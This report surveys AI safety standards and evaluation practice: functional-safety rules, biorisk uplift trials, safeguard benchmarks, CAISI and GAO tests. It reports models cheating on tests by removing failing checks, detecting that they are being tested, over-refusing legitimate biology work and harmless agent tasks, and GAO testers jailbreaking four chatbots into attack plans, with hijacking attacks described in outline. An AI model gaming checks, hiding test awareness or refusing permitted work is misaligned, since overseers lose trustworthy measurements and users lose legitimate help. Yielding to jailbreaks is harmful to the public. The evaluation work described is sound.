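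A single car can need both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 covers problems that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a camera system with no faults may still misidentify a white lorry as sky. Many failures of AI models are of this second kind.

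### Functional safety for AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. TR 5469 examines the use of AI in such systems. Established functional safety standards did not cover this use and in some cases explicitly forbade it.

The report first classifies the AI by its role. In role A, the AI is part of the safety-related system. In role B, engineers use it only while developing that system. In role C, it can affect the safety function indirectly. In role D, engineers have separated it so thoroughly that it has no effect on the safety function.

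The report then sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing standards, but they need additional methods for class II. For class III, TR 5469 identified no methods that would reduce the risk enough in roles A, B or C. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer can check may be class I, while a deep learning model is more likely to be class II or III.

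In role D, engineers can use any class, because a conventional safety function provides the protection. For example, a factory could use a neural network to steer a robot arm and install a separate light curtain that cuts the arm's power when someone steps too close. Only the light curtain would have a SIL.

TR 5469 warns that this kind of supervision may not be feasible where the AI makes highly complex decisions. Human supervisors can also make matters worse. In one of its examples, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes control because the car seems to be driving too cautiously.

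Machine learning also undermines the development practices that IEC 61508 relies on for software. Training data largely replace a written specification, so an assessor cannot trace a behaviour back to a requirement. Engineers can usually test each protective measure in conventional software separately, but training examples added to reduce one danger in a neural network may also change how it handles another. The system's surroundings may also change after testing, for instance when a new season alters the light that reaches a camera.

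TR 5469 is guidance with no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's national standards body, DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, so the new series would not replace IEC 61508. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

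Standards bodies are starting with narrower systems than frontier AI. In June 2026, ISO (2026) published guidance on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but excluded devices that use large language models or generative AI.

### What a failure-rate target for AI would require

Setting a failure-rate target requires defining failure. A relief valve fails if it stays shut above a set pressure, but even psychiatrists disagree about which answers are unsafe for a chatbot that gives mental health advice. TR 5469 warns that a vague specification can undermine the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because engineers need the specification to define the safety function.

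Regulators and developers would also need to know how often the safeguard has to act, and against what. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Based on that rate alone, fewer than one failure in 100 demands, it would reach SIL 2 or better. But attackers search for weaknesses in a classifier, unlike steam acting on a valve. Someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it, so one failure may be followed by thousands.

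The model and its surroundings would have to stay much the same, or testers would need to know which changes invalidate an earlier failure rate. Someone would also have to estimate how often a failure leads to harm, such as the one-in-four estimate used for the fairground ride. For misuse, that estimate depends on the attacker's skill, the other tools available and any safeguards that remain.

AI has the advantage here of being quick to test. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one request in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 requests without a failure, which a computer can run in a day or less. However, this calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the model will later receive. That may be roughly true for an AI that checks parcels on a conveyor belt, but not when attackers are trying to write requests that nobody has tested.

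A failure-rate target therefore makes most sense for accidental failures in a well-defined task. TR 5469 considers whether a safety function still works when someone attacks the AI, but leaves controlling malicious acts to security standards.

Designing even a conventional safeguard around an AI requires some knowledge of the model. Suppose a chemical plant lets an AI agent adjust its pumps and keeps a separate automatic shut-off for high pressure. If the agent causes pressure surges ten times as often as the old controller did, the shut-off has to be ten times as reliable to keep the accident rate the same, which is one SIL higher. TR 5469 gives changes in the demand on a safety system as an example of role C, and states that no adequate methods were known for using a class III model in that role.

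## Testing whether AI models help with biological weapons

AI developers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they test models with substitutes such as exam questions and safe laboratory exercises. They need to find out whether the model gives a person meaningful help towards such a weapon, beyond what other sources already offer, and whether its safeguards block that help. These questions need separate evidence, because a model with dangerous knowledge can still be acceptable to release behind strong safeguards.

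### Three kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind one of the proposed jailbreak ratings, has published a taxonomy of these tests so that companies and outside experts use the same names for them. The taxonomy describes three main methods.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, which a computer can usually score. Testers can repeat it cheaply and compare models.
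- In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and try to get harmful help out of the model, changing their approach as it responds. They can find problems that nobody wrote a question about, but the result depends on who the experts are.
- A controlled trial gives some people the model and others only existing tools, such as a search engine, and compares how well they do. Only this method measures uplift directly.

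The taxonomy also sorts tests by subject: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the model's ability to carry out steps on its own. Testers often run capability tests before the developer adds safeguards, but safeguard tests require the safeguards to be on.

These names make reports easier to read, but two developers can still use the same name for benchmarks of very different difficulty.

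### What eight developers reported

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the published biological evaluations of eight developers for the research group Epoch AI. They found no information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and very little detail from Meta. Benchmarks made up 4 of Anthropic's 10 evaluations for Claude Opus 4, 2 of OpenAI's 4 for o3 and o4-mini, and 4 of Google DeepMind's 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's share is lower than Google DeepMind's because it ran more evaluations of other kinds.

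Three public benchmarks came up most often. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, which Ho and Berg compare to a science quiz. LAB-Bench covers everyday research tasks. In one part, the model has to find mistakes that the test's writers inserted into published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg consider the third, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), much more informative. It comes from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk. Its questions are about how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong, including practical points that textbooks leave out.

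By June 2025, models had saturated most of the public benchmarks, scoring so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguished them. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret because answering test questions correctly doesn't show that a model can help with the practical work of making a weapon.

The benchmarks also left out hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which sceptics consider the main obstacles. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did not rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution.

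### One set of scores, two conclusions

Anthropic and Epoch AI disagreed about what the VCT scores meant, though neither disputed the scores themselves. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties. In its model card for Claude 4, Anthropic called the test saturated because the model scored above this expert baseline. Epoch AI's Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

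The two conclusions suit different uses of the test. Developers can no longer use VCT to rule out danger once models beat experts, because no later score will reassure anyone. Researchers can still use it to track progress until models approach full marks, and o3 scored less than half.

Models have improved since then. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on VCT in early 2025. SecureBio later found that a pre-release OpenAI model outscored every expert in its comparison, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. VCT is therefore useless for ruling out danger. However, the experts' scores are so low that a model can beat all of them without being close to a perfect score.

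Agreeing on a definition of "saturated" would not establish what a score of 43.8% implies about a beginner in a laboratory. The proposal that addresses this gap most directly is a working group launched by the American non-profit NTI and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) sets out a plan to distinguish what a test examines from what its findings can establish. A test may examine a model, a complete system, a set of safeguards, or how people perform with AI. On this approach, a VCT score could support a claim about what a model knows, but a developer would need a trial with people to support a claim about beginners. The group is to include evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US, but it is too new for anyone to know whether they will accept the same limits on their own claims.

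### A trial with 153 beginners

Trials with people are rare because they are slow and difficult. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such studies can take months to plan and run.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of virus production. The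 staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of its level without AI or multiplying it by 2.6.

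The researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, accepted the headline result but challenged many readers' conclusion that beginners failed for lack of hands-on skill. In the original coding for one task, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which implied a 21% success rate at the hands-on stage. The researchers checked the participants' notebooks and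 found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the rate could be as high as 41%. They also found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

This weakens the case for relying on inexperience as a barrier. Mak and other SecureBio scientists had already criticised that case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). But a newer model that gives better advice may still not help more beginners finish, and only another trial could show whether it does.

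Results also depend on the type of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. Those with AI did better than those with only the internet, and better than experts. The study was small, with 10 people on the written tasks and 47 on the coding tasks, and it left out the laboratory work that most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed at.

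The laboratory trial offers some evidence that shared results can reduce disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Because they saw both at once, the survey cannot show how much of the change was due to the trial. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double, so even people who accept a measurement of uplift must still judge how much it raises the risk.

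### How much help is too much

A trial result leads to action only if someone has set a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* finds that the Forum's members had converged on the central question of whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources, although their wording still varied in May 2025.

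| Developer | Who receives the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | "Material uplift" | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex work | Resources available now |
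| Microsoft ("High" level) | Someone with a scientific education | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | A novice with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools of 2021 |

The Forum acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed meaning and that developers must use their own judgement. Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so the help attributed to a new model includes everything chatbots have added since. Under Amazon's wording, a developer could subtract whatever rival models already provide. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's. Hong and colleagues compared AI users with people using the internet of 2025 without AI, which does not exactly match any baseline in the table.

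A fixed-year baseline keeps the standard from weakening as all models improve, but it becomes less realistic over time. The Forum left open whether to use a fixed or moving baseline. Anthropic has used a fixed year here and a moving baseline in its jailbreak scale.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In June, it had described its judgement on Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy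 changes, so the June and September judgements may use different definitions.

In November, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Part of the evidence was a set of reports that expert teams wrote with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can check that the scores rose but not whether Anthropic applied its threshold consistently.

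### A proposed standard for safeguards

Once a developer accepts that a model has dangerous knowledge, the argument moves to the safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from June 2026, starts from the observation that there is no agreed way to judge whether they work. GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations to developers:

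1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, for each category of biological risk, along with how often they block harmless requests.
2. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model does once they have.
3. Assess each major way of offering the model separately, since the safeguards may differ.
4. Specify how safeguards will get stronger as uplift rises, even within one capability tier.
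5. Report how new findings lead to a fresh assessment.
6. Give vetted researchers a route to more capable access as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight where those researchers get looser restrictions.

The third recommendation fits Anthropic's current products well. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model with different safeguards, and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. A single verdict on the model would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two products.

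Developers also need to report how many harmless requests they block. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were legitimate. Fable 5 continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A developer that published only its success at stopping dangerous requests would have no reason to disclose how many legitimate ones it had blocked.

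Shared benchmarks for safeguards now exist. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one that tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing benign ones. Another, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), tested 16 combinations of a model and the software around it. The models missed many disguised threats and refused a significant share of routine research requests. Refusal rates varied so much between developers that the researchers saw no consensus on how much scientific value to give up for safety.

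GovAI also outlines a wider framework, because most current evaluations look only at safeguards on the model itself. Evaluators would have to answer questions about every layer of protection, including who can get access and how the developer monitors use after release. This wider view matters more as models start to operate other software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may weaken the restrictions on specialist biological tools, a risk that a test of a chatbot's answers would miss.

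The answers would then combine into "safeguard levels" that indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment's protections are adequate against. A service's protections might, for instance, be adequate against a lone beginner but not against a well-funded team. A regulator would learn more from these levels than from the ASL-3 label, because they specify the kind of attacker.

If evaluators combine the answers by adding up scores, good monitoring could hide a weak filter, much as the total in Anthropic's jailbreak scale can hide a large capability gain. Biosafety levels avoid this by requiring every listed precaution. GovAI presents its levels as a sketch and its framework as preliminary. Developers could adopt the seven recommendations without either.

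### What testers can safely publish

Laboratories in other fields prove a result by publishing enough detail for others to repeat it, but publishing the details of these tests could help an attacker. A full set of test questions may show which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and a prompt that gets harmful answers from a model may work for anyone who copies it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes dividing information about such tests by audience. The public would get the research question, general method, main findings and limitations, and usually the names of the models. Trusted networks, including government agencies and other developers, would also see detailed methods and full descriptions of the threats the tests represent. Specific weaknesses in a model and private datasets would go only to those who need them, such as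 the developer or a national security agency.

The tier can change with the result, and the Forum advises against publishing findings that reveal a weakness until the developer has fixed it. This is sensible for each finding, but it could make the published findings look more reassuring than the full set. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because such a claim reveals less and outsiders have more reason to check it.

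Secrecy about these tests also extends to details that have little to do with safety. In an example from Ho and Berg, Anthropic set a threshold for its Opus 4 trial at five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, but the model card did not explain whether a score could exceed 100%. Publishing the range of a scale would not help anyone build a weapon. General reporting rules such as STREAM can make such gaps easier to spot. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three developers' reports.

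Another remedy is to use outside evaluators. SecureBio keeps the answers to its private tests from developers, forbids them to train on any part of its evaluations, and gives them only summary scores so that they cannot prepare for particular questions. It publishes independent reports when it considers disclosure appropriate. Researchers can also study safer stand-ins for dangerous work, as Hong and colleagues did, and have specialists review the paper before publication. Their advisory board authorised publication, but one member represented the Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial.

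Under the Forum's tiers, a regulator inside a trusted network could examine a developer's methods in detail and argue about them on equal terms. The public would see only the general method and main findings, and would have to trust the regulator's judgement on the rest.

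## Common methods for running and reporting AI evaluations

Two institutes can report different scores for the same AI model on the same questions if they use different prompts, numbers of attempts or graders. Government institutes have begun to write common rules for running evaluations and reporting how they were run. Most of these rules are drafts or voluntary guidance.

### How the set-up changes the score

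In July 2026 the US testing centre CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download the model's weights and run it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the set-up in unusual detail.

For the mathematics questions, CAISI used a short instruction from Z.ai about how to lay out the answer. Without it, the same model scored 5–10% lower on the same questions.

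Evaluators also need to define what counts as "the same model". Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which can make it less capable. CAISI tested the compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to check for errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of public institutes, warns that a model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it.

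When a model works as an agent, the tester also supplies the software it uses to open files and run commands, and limits how much text the model may process. CAISI tends to report lower scores than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests how well models fix bugs in real programs. CAISI thinks the likely reason is differences in prompts, agent software and text limits.

The wording of a request matters just as much in tests of safeguards. CAISI sent 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them, which on its own would suggest that the model was cautious. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose, and it refused none.

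Graders can also differ in what they measure. CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 complied with a malicious request and, separately, how much relevant detail it gave. The most effective public jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in the model's answers, which a tester measuring only compliance would have missed.

Finally, a model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Some models write that they seem to be in a test, and the network wants evaluators to report this, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Models can also cheat, for example by looking up the answers online or removing a check that their program fails. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while detecting a test could raise or lower its score.

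### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose a jailbreak prompt works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries ten times has an 18% chance of at least one success. That chance rises to slightly better than even with 35 attempts and to about 87% with 100, because the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

A developer could therefore report 2% and a regulator 87% from the same data. Researchers call the second measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

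The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. For example, a model might always answer two of the 100 harmful requests in a test and never answer the other 98. The average success rate is again 2%, but an attacker who wants an answer to one of those 98 will still have nothing after a hundred attempts. To distinguish this model from the first model, testers have to repeat each request several times and report the results for each one separately.

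Real attackers may also do better than the formula suggests, because they learn from failure. CAISI tested for this with hijacking attacks, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept searching for stronger attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models.

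The 2% is an estimate. If a tester saw two successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 7%. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts could then be anywhere from about 20% to more than 99%.

### What testers should record

NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, is for the technical staff who run evaluations. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI, part of NIST, asked readers to identify which of the guide's practices were established and which were only emerging. NIST had not listed a final version by early December.

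The international network built its own guide on this draft. Before running anything, evaluators should write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then keep a record that includes:

- the exact model version and the company hosting it;
- the prompts, and settings such as how long the model may reason;
- whether safeguards were on, and any method used to get past them;
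- the number of attempts at each question and how these combine into one score;
- the scoring rules, with a check of any AI judge against human graders;
- the version of the test code;
- full logs of what the model received and produced.

The results should come with a margin of error.

Giving models different prompts can be fairer than giving them all the same one, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak. The network recommends the same scoring for every model, but accepts that testers may need different prompts to measure the most each model can do.

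Testers may be tempted to keep changing prompts until the score rises, so the network wants them to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another that they have not looked at. As a rough guide, it suggests two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for adjusting the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. It calls mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

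A separate publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers uncertainty. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a particular set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider range of questions the set represents.

If a model always gets the same 80 questions right on a 100-question test, repeating the test always gives 80%, so its benchmark accuracy is certain. But another 100 questions of the same kind might be harder or easier. If the original questions are a random sample, the 95% range for generalised accuracy is roughly 72% to 88%. Reporting 80% without a margin is therefore accurate for this test but overstates how precisely the model's broader skill is known.

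NIST recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates the different sources of variation in the scores. Its researchers tested it on 22 frontier AI models and three common benchmarks, and found that it could measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

The network's guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and uplift studies with people. These include the tests that mattered most in the Fable 5 dispute and in biology. NIST began to address uplift in November 2026, when it published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST adopted in 2026.

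### Joint tests by public institutes

The same network has run joint tests since November 2024 to find out what goes wrong when several countries test a model together. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise and was published under the network's former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated jailbreak attempts and questions about privacy, crime and intellectual property, and had an AI judge score the answers. Speakers of each language then reviewed its scoring. In a second strand, the institutes tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each.

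The judge's scores looked fairly similar across languages, with some outliers in areas such as privacy. But the human reviewers found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, so the similarity was partly due to the judge. Reviewers also disagreed about individual answers within a single language, despite detailed guides and long discussions of the criteria, and asked for finer scoring rules.

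The institutes had already changed their method after the November pilot by agreeing on all the prompts for the cybersecurity tests before starting, and they found that reviewing the results took less time. This is modest evidence for common methods, because it shows that common prompts saved work. The network's summary gives no rate of disagreement for either exercise, so it doesn't show whether common prompts also brought the results closer together.

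The third exercise tested agents. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity strand. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the other strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 158 tasks, split evenly between the two risks, and nine languages. All the agents' tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move.

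The definition of a pass depended on the kind of task. If a user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only by refusing outright. Other tasks were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill might find a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger and refuse to do anything. It would pass if testers counted only thefts, but it fails here because it also refused the legitimate task.

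After the second exercise, the organisers used two AI judges instead of one, translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task, and had people record more about each answer, such as whether the agent invented a tool that did not exist. They also measured a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a judge and a human disagreed about whether the agent passed.

That rate probably understates the disagreement. The human reviewers could see the judges' verdicts while making their own, which may have influenced them. If a judge decided that an agent had completed a fraud and a human thought it had completed only part of one, the two still counted as agreeing, because both outcomes were fails. Seah and colleagues also identify the tested models only as "Model A" and "Model B", which suits an exercise about methods but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

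### Grades and disclosure lists from industry

MLCommons, an industry consortium, condenses its results into grades. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard and counts how often a chatbot gives an unsafe answer. The grades below the top one depend on a reference built from other models:

| Grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all answers |
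| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

A customer can understand "Good" more easily than a page of percentages, but the grade depends on the reference. A chatbot with 2.5% unsafe answers is Good if the reference rate is 2%, but only Fair if MLCommons later adopts a safer reference with a rate of 1%. The grade therefore needs a date and the name of the reference beside it, much like a level on Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

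OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that outside evaluators disclose five things: the system tested, the tools and test software it had, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks made on the results. The list matches much of the network's guide, and this overlap suggests that companies and governments already agree on the basics.

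OpenAI's five items do not include the baseline, the evaluator's funding or the developer's power to edit the report, so an evaluator could satisfy all five and still depend on OpenAI for its income. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, NPR, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the state of the science and the field's independence.

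### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI concluded it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. The choice of benchmark made a large difference:

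| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing programs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI combined all the results with a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability θ for the model and a difficulty δ for the task. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converted the abilities to a points scale, on which DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. This gap means that GPT-5.5 should succeed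 about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

The method is reasonable, but it relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics but clearly lost at rewriting programs. CAISI gave all five subjects equal weight, but a buyer who cares only about mathematics would find hardly any lag, and one who wants a programming agent might find a longer one.

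A sceptic can also object that an American agency is judging a Chinese rival partly with tests the agency wrote. CAISI built PortBench and has not made it public, so DeepSeek cannot check it for mistakes. CAISI also estimated one of the cybersecurity scores from a subset of the tasks. Its first report on DeepSeek had the pointed title *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

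Several facts weaken the charge of bias. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also published findings that favoured DeepSeek, including that V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides some outside support. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. That range covers only cybersecurity, while CAISI's eight-month figure covers five subjects, so the two do not necessarily conflict. On cybersecurity alone, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 to a model released four months earlier, which is within UK AISI's range. The two institutes have also published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3.

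CAISI's reporting had improved by the time it assessed GLM-5.2. The July report sets the developer's claims beside CAISI's own results and gives a margin of error for each score. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on PortBench and DeepSeek V4 scored 43.8, with margins of 4.5 and 5.4 points. The difference is too small to establish that DeepSeek's model is better at the task.

CAISI also acknowledges an important limit to its safeguard tests. It tested the American models with their public filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai's service may have. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. The comparison is fair for people who download the weights, who could remove the model's remaining safeguards anyway, but it may not be fair for customers of Z.ai's own service.

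Good reporting has therefore narrowed this dispute without ending it. Readers can now see that the gap between the two-month and eight-month figures comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks. Which benchmarks matter most depends on the purpose, which reporting rules don't determine. The complaint about PortBench needs a different remedy, such as letting another country's institute run the hidden test and inspect its questions.

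### The covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, secretly tested chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released to the public on 18 November, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible plans for an attack.

Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid. GAO then picked the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each one to a scenario. It labelled the platforms A to D and did not reveal in its public summary which letter belongs to which company.

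Every platform took less than 12 hours. GAO's prompts set off the safeguards each time, and some led to refusals, deleted answers or suspended accounts, but the testers got past the safeguards with common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

This is strong evidence that such a failure is possible. One success is enough to disprove a claim that safeguards always work, and the testers used ordinary products under realistic conditions. Because the tests were secret, the companies also could not prepare for them.

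The results are much weaker as a measure of how dangerous the chatbots are. Each platform was tested on only one scenario, so a better result for Platform A than for Platform C could be due to the different tasks rather than a difference in safety. Testing every platform on both scenarios would have taken eight tests instead of four. A name such as "Gemini" also covers several models, which the company updates often, so a later tester would need the exact version and date to find out whether a fix had worked.

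The number of attempts also matters. A plan that took 200 prompts and three suspended accounts would deter more attackers than one that took a single prompt, even if both were finished within 12 hours. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The most serious objection is that GAO's summary does not describe a comparison group without chatbots, like the one in Hong and colleagues' biology trial. GAO accepts that the information was not new, but argues that the speed is dangerous because the chatbots assembled it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO would have needed a comparison group to measure that gain. Officials and Anthropic disagreed over much the same point in June.

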